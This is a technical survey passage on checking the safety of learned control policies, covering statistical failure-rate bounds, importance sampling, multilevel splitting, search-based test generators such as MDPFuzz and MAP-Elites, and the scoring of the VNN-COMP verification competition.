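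Akinwande and colleagues tested a third version of the pendulum, replacing its continuous motion with forward Euler steps, which assume that the state changes at a constant rate during each step. Sampled runs then violated the pendulum requirement, and other runs missed the goal in two TORA tasks that the competition tools had verified in continuous time.

The TORA result is to be expected, because Euler steps add energy to a simulated spring. Ten steps over five seconds roughly triple the swing of a simple frictionless spring, which in reality would stay the same size. A proof for a model that uses such steps also covers only the moments at which they occur, so a fast robot could pass through a thin wall between two steps.

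The verification result for VerticalCAS, which tells a pilot to climb or descend, depends on how the pilot is modeled. The requirement should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the competition permits tools to check a single choice at each step instead. For a starting vertical speed of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but found a violation when the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together. The two choices differ by at most about 4 feet per second squared.

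At a starting speed of −19.5, both tools proved safety for both kinds of pilot, but these proofs don't cover every pilot. The choice that brings the aircraft closest at one step may not be the most dangerous over the whole run, because it can change the advisories that follow. With up to three choices at each of ten steps, a pilot could follow as many as 59,049 sequences of choices.

Engineers can make a proof more robust by allowing for errors in the model. In the cart example, let the next state be x − bu, where b measures how strongly the motor responds. The original proof assumed that b = 0.5. If b is anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, each step still shrinks the distance to at most 60% of its previous value, so a new proof can cover the whole range. If b is 2.1, each step increases the distance by 10% and the cart eventually leaves the track.

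The form of the error matters as well as its size. The unicycle task includes a small disturbance to the vehicle's acceleration, which JuliaReach treats as unknown but constant. JuliaReach's proof therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that changes during the run, such as a gust of wind.

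## Estimating how often the policy fails

A verifier for whole runs has to allow for every disturbance in its model, however unlikely. It returns "violated" both for a drone that crashes on every other flight and for one that only a once-in-a-century gust could crash. Statistical model checking distinguishes these cases by bounding the probability of failure. It runs the policy many times in a model of the environment, applies the test oracle to each run, and calculates the bound from the share of runs that fail.

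### Sampling runs on Racetrack

An MDP doesn't specify which actions the agent takes. Once a policy chooses them, only the random events are undetermined, so a computer can simulate a run by drawing each event with the right probability. Deep statistical model checking, which Mazouni and colleagues credit to Gros and colleagues, applies this kind of simulation to neural policies. It only queries the network and doesn't store past states, so it can handle very large models. The largest Racetrack model had almost 150 million states, but enlarging the map hardly changed the number of runs per estimate.

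The method needs an executable model, which for Racetrack is a file in the modelling language JANI. The file contains the map, the rules for updating the car's position and velocity, and the probability that an acceleration has no effect, usually 20% in these experiments.

With a formal model, another program can also calculate the best result any policy could achieve. In one stress test, the developers raised the probability of a failed acceleration to 50%, which meant even a perfect policy would sometimes miss the goal. The learned policy's success rate was close to the best possible near the finish line but well below it elsewhere, so the unreliable acceleration explained only part of its failures.

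The developers also estimated success rates separately for each starting square. These estimates showed that between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, one policy's chance of reaching the goal from some squares near the start fell below 25%, even though its average reward rose slightly.

### How many runs are enough

The reasoning that ε-ProVe applies to sampled inputs also works for whole runs. If n independent runs all pass, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability p is the value that would make such a result only 5% likely:

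(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a policy completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. At one second of computing per run, three million runs take about 35 days on a single processor.

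Even a failure rate of one in a million runs may be too high. If each run covers ten seconds of driving, that rate means one failure about every 2,800 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would have one about every three days.

A single failure in n runs raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Developers may prefer to retrain the policy and start a new count, but each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If 20 successive policies each have a true failure rate of one in a million runs, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them completes three million runs without a failure.

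When some runs fail, testers can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the observed failure rate p̂ is likely to be from the true rate p:

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Estimating p to within 0.01 with 95% confidence means setting ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05, which gives n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²), or 18,445 runs.

Corso and colleagues also apply Hoeffding's inequality to the case with no failures. The result is valid but requires far more runs than the direct calculation:

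| Upper bound on failure rate | Clean runs, direct calculation | Clean runs, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 18,445 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 184 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 1.8 trillion |

Hoeffding's inequality gives more runs than necessary here because it has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where results vary most. With the usual normal approximation, estimating the rate to within one percentage point takes about 9,600 runs if the true rate is 50% but only 380 if it is 1%. In the Racetrack experiments, half-trained policies also took the most runs to assess. Barely trained policies needed few because they nearly always crashed, and well-trained ones because they nearly always reached the goal.

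An error of 0.01 is also far too large for rare failures, because it doesn't distinguish one failure in 1,000 runs from one in a million. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the Go2, a four-legged robot, that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 simulated runs. Observing one failure takes about 2,800 runs on average. Observing 100 takes about 280,000, and the standard error is then still about 10% of the estimate. If a real robot failed at the same rate, 50 trials would have a 98% chance of showing no failures.

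### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulator and then corrects for the change. Let p(x) be the real probability of a set of events x, such as the weather and the movements of pedestrians, and let q(x) be the probability with which the tester generates it. The estimate from N runs is

P̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all runs i that fail

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road in one run out of 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in a fifth of those runs. The true collision rate is 2 in 100,000. The tester makes a pedestrian step out in half of all runs, so each collision gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. A thousand runs then produce about 100 collisions, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would take five million runs to produce as many collisions.

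Now suppose that one run in 1,000 has an icy road instead, and the car crashes in a tenth of those runs. The true rate rises to 12 in 100,000. If the tester never generates icy roads, the estimate stays at 2 in 100,000.

If the tester generates ice in one run out of 100,000, the estimate is correct on average but almost always wrong. If 1,000 testers each do 1,000 runs, about 999 see no crash on ice and report a failure rate of roughly 2 in 100,000. The remaining tester sees one such crash, gives it a weight of 0.001/0.00001 = 100, and reports a failure rate of 10%.

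*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem "under-coverage". Reijsbergen warns in a thesis on simulating rare failures that a badly chosen q can give the estimate infinite variance. According to Corso and colleagues, large weights indicate a poor choice, but a tester who never draws an icy road won't see the large weight that would reveal the problem.

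As a precaution, the Go2 study draws some of its runs from the original distribution. If a tenth of the runs come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limit prevents the absurd estimate of 10%, but the 100 runs from the original distribution still have only about a 1% chance of including a crash on ice.

Long runs make the weights less stable, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If each of 100 steps has a weight of 1.1, the run has a weight of almost 14,000.

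The ideal q would generate only failures, in their true proportions, but building it requires already knowing the failure probability. The cross-entropy method approximates this ideal in stages. The tester runs a batch, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, adjusts q to generate more runs like them, and repeats until a batch contains real failures.

*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) points out that this becomes less stable when failures fall into several separate groups. For example, a car might skid in a strong wind from either side. If the first batch contains mostly wind from the left, q may shift so far that it almost never samples wind from the right.

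Using a mixture of several distributions for q can help. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates for failure probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, and an advantage over two other methods that grew as failures became rarer. The test problems came from general engineering, so they don't show how well the method would work on a learned policy.

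Testers can also look for dangerous situations using earlier versions of the policy, saved during training. Corso and colleagues explain that these versions fail more often but in related ways. A fault that appeared only late in training would not show up in them.

Another way to reduce the number of runs is to train a fast statistical model to predict which situations cause failures. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) combined such a model with importance sampling and reported needing orders of magnitude fewer samples. They tested it on a neural network that detects runways, which is a simpler case than a policy.

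Importance sampling can also supplement a proof whose model may be wrong. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) start from a safety analysis that may rest on a simplified model, then estimate how often the system violates its specification. If the estimate is low enough, it can support certification; otherwise, the analysis needs to be more precise.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides a rare failure into stages, each fairly common among the runs that reached the previous one. Suppose a tester scores every run by how close the car came to hitting something. If one run in ten comes within five metres, a tenth of those come within three metres, and so on through six levels ending in a collision, the probability of a collision is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

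The tester starts with 1,000 ordinary runs, keeps the 100 that come closest to failure, and copies each ten times. The tester then makes small random changes to the disturbances in each copy, accepting or rejecting them by a rule that keeps the runs within the current level and preserves the original probabilities. The share of the new runs that reach the next level is the next factor in the product.

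With ten rounds of changes at each of the five later levels, this method takes 51,000 simulations. Ordinary sampling would take a million simulations, on average, to produce one collision. The method also works fairly well with many variables, and Corso and colleagues report that researchers have used it on driving policies.

However, this method depends on near misses leading gradually to failures. A policy might brake well for everything except white lorries, which it doesn't detect. A run in which a white lorry passes at a distance looks safe, so the tester discards it, even though a small change could have put the lorry in the car's path. One common kind of near miss can also crowd out the others among the 100 runs that the tester keeps. The final estimate then leaves out any failures that the discarded runs would have led to.

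### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. It often uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that chooses the disturbances, such as gusts of wind. At every step, the adversary's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it receives a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure has the highest total reward.

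For example, a crash that requires three gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, has a total probability of 0.001 and a score of −6.9. A crash that requires a single gust with a probability of 0.0001 scores −9.2, so the adversary learns to cause the three-gust crash.

The probability of this one sequence is only a lower bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 other sequences also end in a crash, each with a probability of 0.0001, the total failure rate is 10.1%, about a hundred times the probability of the most likely crash. The adversary gets no extra reward for finding a different kind of failure, so it may keep producing variations on the first.

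In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), adaptive stress testing and a method based on diffusion models both found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary sampling found none. This is consistent with an upper bound of 3/n on the failure probability after n runs without a failure, because the failures may be rarer than the bound. In *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on checking safety-critical systems, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues therefore treat finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks.

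### The failure rate in tests and in use

A policy's failure rate depends on the distribution of situations it encounters. Suppose a driving policy fails half the time when low sun shines into its camera, and never fails otherwise. If low sun occurs in 0.1% of tests, the failure rate in testing is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.05%. If it occurs in 5% of actual use, the failure rate in use is 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5%, or 50 times as high. Running more tests with the same proportion of low sun would estimate the 0.05% more precisely, but would not bring the estimate closer to 2.5%.

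Engineers can avoid this by testing each condition separately. If condition k makes up a share wₖ of actual use and the policy fails in a fraction Pₖ of those cases, the overall failure rate is

P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + …

Ten thousand ordinary tests would include only about ten with low sun, so the tester has to generate more low-sun tests deliberately. The separate estimates remain useful if the policy moves to a sunnier region, because engineers only have to change the weights. However, the conditions have to be specific enough. If "low sun" covers both dry and wet roads and the policy does worse on wet ones, a change in rainfall would also change Pₖ.

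If the exact shares are unknown, a limit on the mismatch still gives a weaker bound. If no situation is more than r times as common in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most r times the rate in testing, so n runs without a failure give an upper bound of about 3r/n. With r = 50, three million such runs give a bound of 50 in a million instead of one in a million. If some situations in use never occur in testing, no value of r is large enough, and the runs give no bound.

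The policy also affects which situations arise. For example, a cautious car might leave larger gaps, so other drivers might cut in more often. The weights should therefore describe conditions that the policy can't influence, such as the weather, and the simulator has to model how other drivers respond.

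## Searching for situations in which the policy fails

Most random tests put a well-trained policy in situations it handles easily. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) tested a simulated self-driving car and found about one failure on average in 100 random tracks, compared with 42 in 100 tracks chosen by a directed search. The 42% failure rate does not measure how often the car fails in use, because the search picked those tracks for being difficult.

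### The common loop

Most test generators keep a pool of situations. They repeatedly choose one, alter it slightly, run the policy from the altered situation, apply the test oracle, and decide whether to add the altered situation to the pool.

Suppose a lander starts with a sideways push of 300 and lands with a reward of 210. The generator raises the push to 320, and the reward falls to 150. The landing still succeeds, so the oracle reports a pass, but the lower reward suggests that a push of 340 might be worse. A generator that keeps the second situation can modify it further, whereas random testing picks each new situation without using earlier results. As with multilevel splitting, this helps only if modifying situations that nearly fail tends to produce ones that do fail.

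### MDPFuzz

MDPFuzz applies this loop to any policy whose states and rewards the tester can observe. It alters only the starting situation. Pang and colleagues filled the pool by random sampling for two hours and then ran the loop for 12 hours. For each situation in the pool, MDPFuzz stores the total reward, sensitivity and density.

Sensitivity measures how much the reward changes after a small random change Δ to the situation:

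|r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖

Here r is the original reward, r_Δ is the reward after the change, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change. If a change of size 10 lowers the reward from 210 to 160, the sensitivity is 5. Measuring sensitivity takes an extra run for every situation in the pool.

Density measures how closely a run resembles earlier ones. For a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, it is

p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

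Each fraction estimates how likely the next state is, given the current one. MDPFuzz calculates the values of p with two Gaussian mixture models (weighted sums of bell-shaped distributions), one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. A low density means the policy has done something new, such as turning back at a junction where it had always gone straight.

Pang and colleagues found that comparing a new run directly with 3,000 stored runs took 157 seconds, while calculating its density took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs.

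The loop then works as follows:

1. Choose a situation from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
2. Alter it at random, within limits that keep it valid.
3. Run the policy and record the reward and the sequence of states.
4. If the run fails, add the situation to the list of failures.
5. If the run passes, add the situation to the pool if its reward is lower than that of the situation it came from, or if its density is below a threshold τ.

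The first condition in step 5 moves the search towards failure, and the second keeps it from exploring only one kind of run. Both have weaknesses. The reward is a useful guide only if it falls as the policy gets closer to failing. If a robot loses no reward for passing within a centimetre of a wall, for example, the reward can't guide the search towards a collision.

The density depends on the length of the run. Suppose p(s₀) is 1 and every fraction is 0.97. The density is then about 0.05 after 100 steps and about 0.002 after 200. With a threshold of 0.01, the longer run counts as new and the shorter one doesn't, although every step in both runs was equally familiar.

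Pang and colleagues tested five policies with MDPFuzz and found 598 failures, more than 80 for each. For one driving policy, two hours of random sampling produced one crash, and MDPFuzz then found 164 collisions in 12 hours. Retraining the policies on the failures removed 79% of the crashes. However, they didn't run random testing for the same 12 hours, and a later replication disputes that MDPFuzz's density condition helps.

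### Saving simulator runs

Genetic search also uses the loop, but it can combine two situations as well as alter one. Zolfagharian and colleagues apply it to whole recorded runs. Mazouni and colleagues describe each run as a member of the population, with state-action pairs as its "genes". The search can start from runs recorded during training and create new ones without using the simulator. The tester then has to check that the policy would choose the actions in each failing run. Zolfagharian and colleagues also train a decision tree on the results, which gives engineers readable rules about where the policy fails.

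Another way to save time is to train a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts the outcome of a simulation. In *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) tested Pylot, a driving system made of several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. Each scenario took five to ten minutes to simulate, so a 12-hour search could run at most 144 of them.

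The tool SAMOTA first simulates a small set of scenarios, then uses the results to train surrogate models that predict how badly a scenario would violate each of six requirements, such as staying in lane and avoiding pedestrians. A genetic search uses these surrogates to evaluate many scenarios. For each requirement that no test has yet violated, SAMOTA simulates only two scenarios: the one with the worst predicted violation and the one for which the surrogates' predictions differ most. The second simulation is useful even if it reveals no violation, because it corrects the surrogates where they are least reliable. One round of this search therefore needs at most 12 simulations.

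A single surrogate for all scenarios may miss detail around the most dangerous ones. SAMOTA therefore also groups the most dangerous scenarios by similarity, trains a separate surrogate for each group, and searches again within each group. It found more violations in the same time than random search and two genetic algorithms that didn't use surrogates.

Surrogates work best when a few numbers describe the whole test. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022), which introduced MORLOT, leaves SAMOTA out of its comparison for this reason. A test in that study can be a sequence of up to 2,500 changes to the environment, and a surrogate is unlikely to predict the result of such a long sequence accurately.

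Biagiola and Tonella train their surrogate on data that developers already have, the many failures a policy makes while it is learning. The surrogate is a classifier that predicts whether the finished policy will fail in a given situation. They leave out the earliest part of training, when the policy acts almost at random and fails everywhere. Their tool, Indago, then calculates which input has the most influence on the prediction and alters it to raise the predicted chance of failure. In a parking task, for example, it might turn the car to face away from its space. Indago simulates only the altered situation with the highest predicted chance of failure.

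The classifiers were poor. For the driving task, only 25% of the situations the classifier marked as failures were failures, and it missed 88% of all failures. It still helped the search, because it only had to indicate which direction was more dangerous. When Biagiola and Tonella resumed training on the failures they found, the policies learned to handle all of them, which shows that the failures were avoidable.

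Replaying situations in which the policy failed during training can also work. In the parking task, this produced 31 failures, more than either of Indago's two best settings. In the driving task, it produced 13, compared with 42 for Indago's best setting. A tester who has the training records can therefore try replaying first, but a company that buys a finished policy may not have them.

### Looking for different failures

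A search that rewards only failure tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Quality diversity search instead looks for the worst result within each type of behaviour. The tester chooses two measurements of the policy's behaviour, divides their ranges into a grid, and keeps one situation per cell. For the lander, Mazouni and colleagues measure where the craft first touches the ground and how fast it is falling then. The search adds a new situation if its cell is empty. Otherwise, the new situation replaces the existing one only if it leads to a lower reward.

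This version is called MAP-Elites. Another version, novelty search, ignores the reward and keeps situations that lead to behaviour unlike anything seen so far.

In their 2024 study of fault diversity, Mazouni and colleagues compared both versions with MDPFuzz and random testing on three tasks. In Lunar Lander, the tests varied the initial push. In Bipedal Walker, they varied 15 obstacles in front of a two-legged robot. In Taxi, they varied the positions of the taxi and passenger and the destination on an 18-by-13 grid. Each method ran 5,000 tests, and Mazouni and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times with different random seeds. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing.

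| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three tasks. Novelty search sometimes did better, but its results varied widely between repetitions.

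The evidence that these methods find more varied failures is weaker. In Lunar Lander, MAP-Elites found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, and novelty search found them in 138% more. In the other two tasks, neither differed significantly from random testing. The measure also favours MAP-Elites because it works by filling the same grid that Mazouni and colleagues used to score every method.

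The results also depend on the choice of measurements. For Bipedal Walker, Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs, drawn from quantities such as the angle of the robot's body, the force on its joints and how often both feet left the ground. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more failures than random testing, depending on the pair. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more. Novelty search does not use the reward, so it depends entirely on the measurements, and a poor choice can make it worse than random testing.

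### Why counting failures is misleading

If a lander crashes after a push of 340, it will probably also crash after pushes of 340.1 and 340.2. A test generator can therefore report thousands of failures that all come from one weakness, while another that finds three separate weaknesses may report only three failures.

Biagiola and Tonella therefore sorted the failures from all the methods they compared into groups with similar behaviour. They measured what share of the groups each method reached, and how evenly its failures were spread across them. If a fraction ηᵢ of a method's failures falls into group i, and there are k groups, the evenness is

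−(η₁ log₂ η₁ + η₂ log₂ η₂ + …) / log₂ k

With 100 failures and four groups, an even split gives 100%. A split of 97, 1, 1 and 1 gives only 12%, although the method has reached every group. These are the average results for 100 tracks in the driving task:

| Method | Failures | Groups reached | Evenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 10% | 0% |
| Classifier picks from random tracks | 5 | 75% | 38% |
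| Indago with hill climbing | 11 | 100% | 87% |
| Indago with genetic search | 42 | 70% | 13% |

Hill climbing improves one situation at a time, whereas genetic search evolves a whole population of situations. Genetic search found 42 failures and hill climbing found 11, but most of the 42 were alike, so developers would learn more about what to fix from the failures that hill climbing found.

### Why coverage has no accepted definition

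In ordinary software, testers can measure coverage as the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. This measure isn't useful for a neural network, because a typical network performs the same series of calculations for every input. A single test would cover every line of its code and reveal almost nothing about its behaviour.

Researchers have proposed many substitutes, but these substitutes measure different things. MDPFuzz uses the density of state sequences, Mazouni and colleagues count grid cells, and Biagiola and Tonella count groups of failures. Others count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, which requires white-box access.

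These measures can give conflicting results for the same tests. In Lunar Lander, the two quality diversity methods found failures in far more cells than random testing did. But Mazouni and colleagues also found that the final states of those failed runs were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. They suggest that the craft first touched down in many different places and then slid into the same edge of the landscape. Whether these failures count as different faults depends on whether the developer cares more about the landing or the crash.

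The percentages also lack a reliable total, because nobody knows how many kinds of behaviour or failure are possible. Some of the 2,500 cells in the grid may describe impossible behaviour, which no search could find. Indago's groups contain only failures that the compared methods found, so hill climbing's 100% doesn't mean that it found every kind of failure. Adding another method to the comparison could reveal new groups and lower hill climbing's score, even if its tests stayed the same.

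### What the tester has to supply

All of these methods treat the policy as a black box, but the tester first has to define suitable alterations for each new task. For Taxi, it is enough to move a starting position or the destination by one square. For the driving task, Biagiola and Tonella describe a track as a list of straight sections and curves. An alteration can turn a left curve into a right one, but the method also needs rules that reject tracks that cross themselves or turn too sharply, to reduce the number of unrealistic tests and spurious failures.

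The tester also has to set parameters. MDPFuzz needs the number of bell curves in each mixture model, the threshold τ, and a weight for how quickly the models adapt to new runs. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues point out that suitable values are not obvious and that the original study didn't examine their effect. Novelty search needs a threshold for how different a behaviour must be to count as new. Mazouni and colleagues used 0.9 for Taxi and 0.005 for the other two tasks, and had to run preliminary experiments to find these values.

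Finally, the simulator has to start from the exact situation that the generator chose. Many simulators can only reset to a random starting state. Even when a tester can set the state, mistakes are easy to make. In the original MDPFuzz code for one task, the pool stored references to starting states instead of copies. The simulator changed these states as it ran, so the pool filled up with the final states of earlier runs.

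Some simulators also have randomness that the tester can't remove. Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues found no way to control which direction other vehicles take at junctions in CARLA, so a crash may not happen again when the tester repeats the run. Biagiola and Tonella dealt with a similar problem by running each situation ten times and counting a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of the runs. This method needs ten times as many runs and misses situations in which the policy fails less often.

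Gimitest, an open-source tool from Gross and colleagues, reduces some of this work. Simulators that follow the Gymnasium interface have one function to reset the environment and another to advance it by one step. Gimitest wraps both functions, so a tester can change the environment before or after each call without rewriting the simulator. The wrappers can set the starting push, add noise to the observations or record every action. Gimitest also works with several policies acting together.

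Gross and colleagues ran random, evolutionary and fuzzing searches on the same Lunar Lander policy. The evolutionary and fuzzing searches found tight clusters of failures, but random testing showed more clearly that the policy was especially unsafe when the initial push was downwards and to the right. A tester who used only evolutionary search or only fuzzing might have missed this pattern.

Gimitest makes the methods easier to apply but doesn't choose the alterations or the parameters. Gross and colleagues don't measure how much time it saves or compare it with other tools. The tool can't yet run tests in parallel, and they haven't studied it with external simulators such as CARLA.

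### Tests that work for more than one policy

Developers usually train many versions of a policy, and a search for failures in one version may reveal little about the next. Betten and colleagues therefore select tests that are difficult for policies in general. A test's score is the share of m policies that fail it. Since at least one policy has to pass, the highest possible score is (m − 1)/m, which is 50% with two policies, 80% with five and 95% with 20. Each extra policy requires the same amount of additional testing but raises the maximum score by less.

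One study trained more than 100 policies for each of four simplified Atari games, then used MDPFuzz to search for tests that the best policy failed. In Breakout, a separate group of 20 strong policies failed only 23.5% of the solvable tests that this one policy failed. Choosing the tests with 15 policies instead raised the failure rate by about 17 percentage points. In the other three games, the increase was between 5 and 10 points.

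An original failure was certainly avoidable if at least one of the 15 policies passed the same test. This was true of 89% of the candidate tests in Seaquest and 38% in Space Invaders. Some of the remaining tests may be solvable, but Betten and colleagues suspect that many are not.

Betten and colleagues also sort the tests into a grid, as MAP-Elites does, to avoid collecting near-copies. The grid's two axes measure how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their first action. Compared with taking the 2,500 most difficult tests, this raised the number of different observations per test from 2.3 to 30.9 in Space Invaders but lowered it from 14.4 to 12.2 in Breakout. Measurements designed for any game therefore don't suit every game equally well.

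A suite of the most difficult tests can also favour one policy. In Asterix, a single policy accounted for 91% of the passes on the 2,500 most difficult tests. It would have looked far better than the others on that suite, although all 20 policies had earned similar rewards in ordinary play. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly among the policies.

Developers can use such a suite to find common weaknesses early and run the computationally intensive searches only on the final version. In these experiments, however, the same training script produced both the policies used to select the tests and the policies evaluated on them. A policy trained by another method might have different weaknesses, which this suite might not reveal.

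## Why the ranking of verification tools changes between benchmarks

The tool nnenum came sixth out of seven overall in the 2025 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, but tied for first on ACAS Xu, the aircraft policy. The overall ranking depends heavily on which benchmarks the competition includes and how it scores them, so an engineer with a small policy to verify could choose badly by relying on it.

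### How the competition works

VNN-COMP tests verifiers on single decisions. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. The 2025 edition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, had 16 benchmarks in a regular track and nine in an extended track. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, which probably favours benchmarks that many tools can handle.

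Developers can use different settings for each benchmark. NNV's team adapts its method to the benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's team says its tool needs no tuning. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) scheduled the benchmark vote for 29 May and the deadline for tool scripts for 30 June, which left developers a month to prepare for the chosen benchmarks. In 2025, the organisers published the final test instances only after developers had chosen their settings, so developers could tune a tool to a type of problem but not to the exact instances.

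A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. For each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool scores 100, and a tool with a negative total scores 0. They then add up each tool's scores across all the benchmarks.

This gives small benchmarks a lot of weight. Cersyve, which contains safety certificates for controllers, has 12 instances. SafeNLP, which contains networks that classify sentences, has 1,080. CORA gave one wrong answer on each. On safeNLP, the mistake lowered its score by 1.4. On cersyve, CORA had 110 points from 11 correct answers, and the penalty reduced this to minus 40, so its benchmark score was 0 instead of 91.7.

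### The overall ranking

The organisers scored the 2025 results in two ways. Under strict scoring, a counterexample counts only if it breaks the property when the organisers run the network themselves. Tolerant scoring allows an error of one millionth. The table shows the scores for the regular track, where the maximum is 1,600.

| Tool | Strict | Tolerant | Benchmarks entered |
|---|---|---|---|
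| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 16 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 15 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 14 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 15 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 9 |

NNV and nnenum swap places because of one benchmark, the image collection CIFAR-100. NNV reported proofs for 190 of the benchmark's 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools' results must have conflicted on at least 19. The strict version counted all of NNV's proofs as correct. The tolerant version counted 19 as wrong, and NNV's score on this benchmark fell from 100 to 0. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which probably explains both the large number of proofs and the errors.

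A tool scores zero on any benchmark it doesn't enter. PyRAT and NNV have no results on SoundnessBench, which tests whether verifiers report false proofs, and CORA has none on two other benchmarks. Nnenum has none on five, including cersyve and two large image benchmarks, and SobolBox has none on seven. Nnenum averaged 67 and NNV 53 over the benchmarks each entered, even under the strict version.

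### Results by benchmark

The two versions give the same scores on these seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | nnenum | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 59.1 | 100 | 78.5 |
| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic) | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 100 |
| SAT ReLU (logic puzzles) | 2–100 | 100 | 100 | 59.0 | 100 | 18.0 | 44.0 | 0 |
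| NN4Sys (databases and video streaming) | 1–308 | 100 | 61.9 | 20.6 | – | 8.8 | 11.3 | 55.2 |
| MalBeWare (malware) | about 4,000 | 100 | 97.3 | 92.7 | 64.7 | 35.3 | 91.3 | – |
| CORA (images) | 784 or 3,072 | 100 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 93.5 | 49.7 | 15.0 | – |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 9,408 | 100 | 78.9 | 58.9 | 2.9 | 0.6 | – | – |

SobolBox came last overall but third on NN4Sys, well ahead of PyRAT. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such verdicts are unsound. On the logic puzzles, where the correct answers are known in advance, 33 of its verdicts were wrong.

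The α,β-CROWN team proposed four of the 16 regular benchmarks, one of them with outside partners. These four account for about 116 of the 137 points by which α,β-CROWN beat NeuralSAT under the strict version. Without them, α,β-CROWN would still have come first, but by only 21 points out of 1,200. Two of the four use large image networks, so they may simply be harder.

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN again came first in the 2026 edition, out of 13 tools. A new tool, vibecheck, came second. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT stayed third, and NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth, although the two competition reports list the same version of NeuralSAT. Seven benchmarks from the 2025 extended track had moved into the regular track. In 2025, PyRAT had results on five of them and NeuralSAT on two. PyRAT had also switched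 to a machine with a graphics processor. Both changes could have helped it overtake NeuralSAT.

### Reversals on learned policies

The comparison by Marzari and colleagues is more directly relevant than VNN-COMP, where most benchmarks are not policies. Tools that performed similarly on ACAS Xu differed on three other policy tasks, with α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl among those that performed well. All the policies are fully connected ReLU networks, so differences in network type can't explain the result.

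The order also changes among tools that map unsafe inputs. The table shows how long each tool took and, in brackets, how much of the unsafe region it covered:

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS (aircraft advisories) | 12.8 s (90.8%) | 0.65 s (90.5%) | 0.3 s (90.5%) |
| Cart Pole | 32.4 s (75.5%) | 2 s (76.5%) | 4.5 s (76.8%) |
| Lunar Lander | 85.4 s (75.1%) | 12.2 s (76.5%) | 59 s (75.6%) |
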